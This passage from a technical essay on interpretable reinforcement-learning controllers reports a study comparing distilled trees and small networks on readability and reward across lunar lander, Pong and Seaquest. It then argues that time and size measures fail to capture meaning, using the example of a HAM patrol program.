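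The study applied this method to about 40,000 controllers distilled from neural networks. Trees made decisions faster than small networks because each decision uses only one path through the tree, but a network could be smaller than a tree. No type of controller balanced readability and reward best on every task. A small network was best for the lunar lander and a tree for Pong. In Seaquest, where the state has 180 variables, none of the simple controllers reached the score that counted as solving the game.

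These results support one reply to the critics, that making a controller readable doesn't always reduce its reward. Lunar lander controllers could become simpler up to a point without earning less reward, and only relatively simple controllers solved Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can help a controller generalise.

But time and bytes don't measure meaning. Replacing the name "pole angle" with "f2" would make a program shorter but harder to understand. Loops are also a problem because the length of an unfolded loop can change from step to step, an issue Kohler and colleagues leave for later work. A HAM is full of loops, and its text doesn't change during training, so either automatic measure, if applied only to the nine machines of the Deliver-Patrol program, would give the same score to a robot that patrols and one that waits in the mail room.
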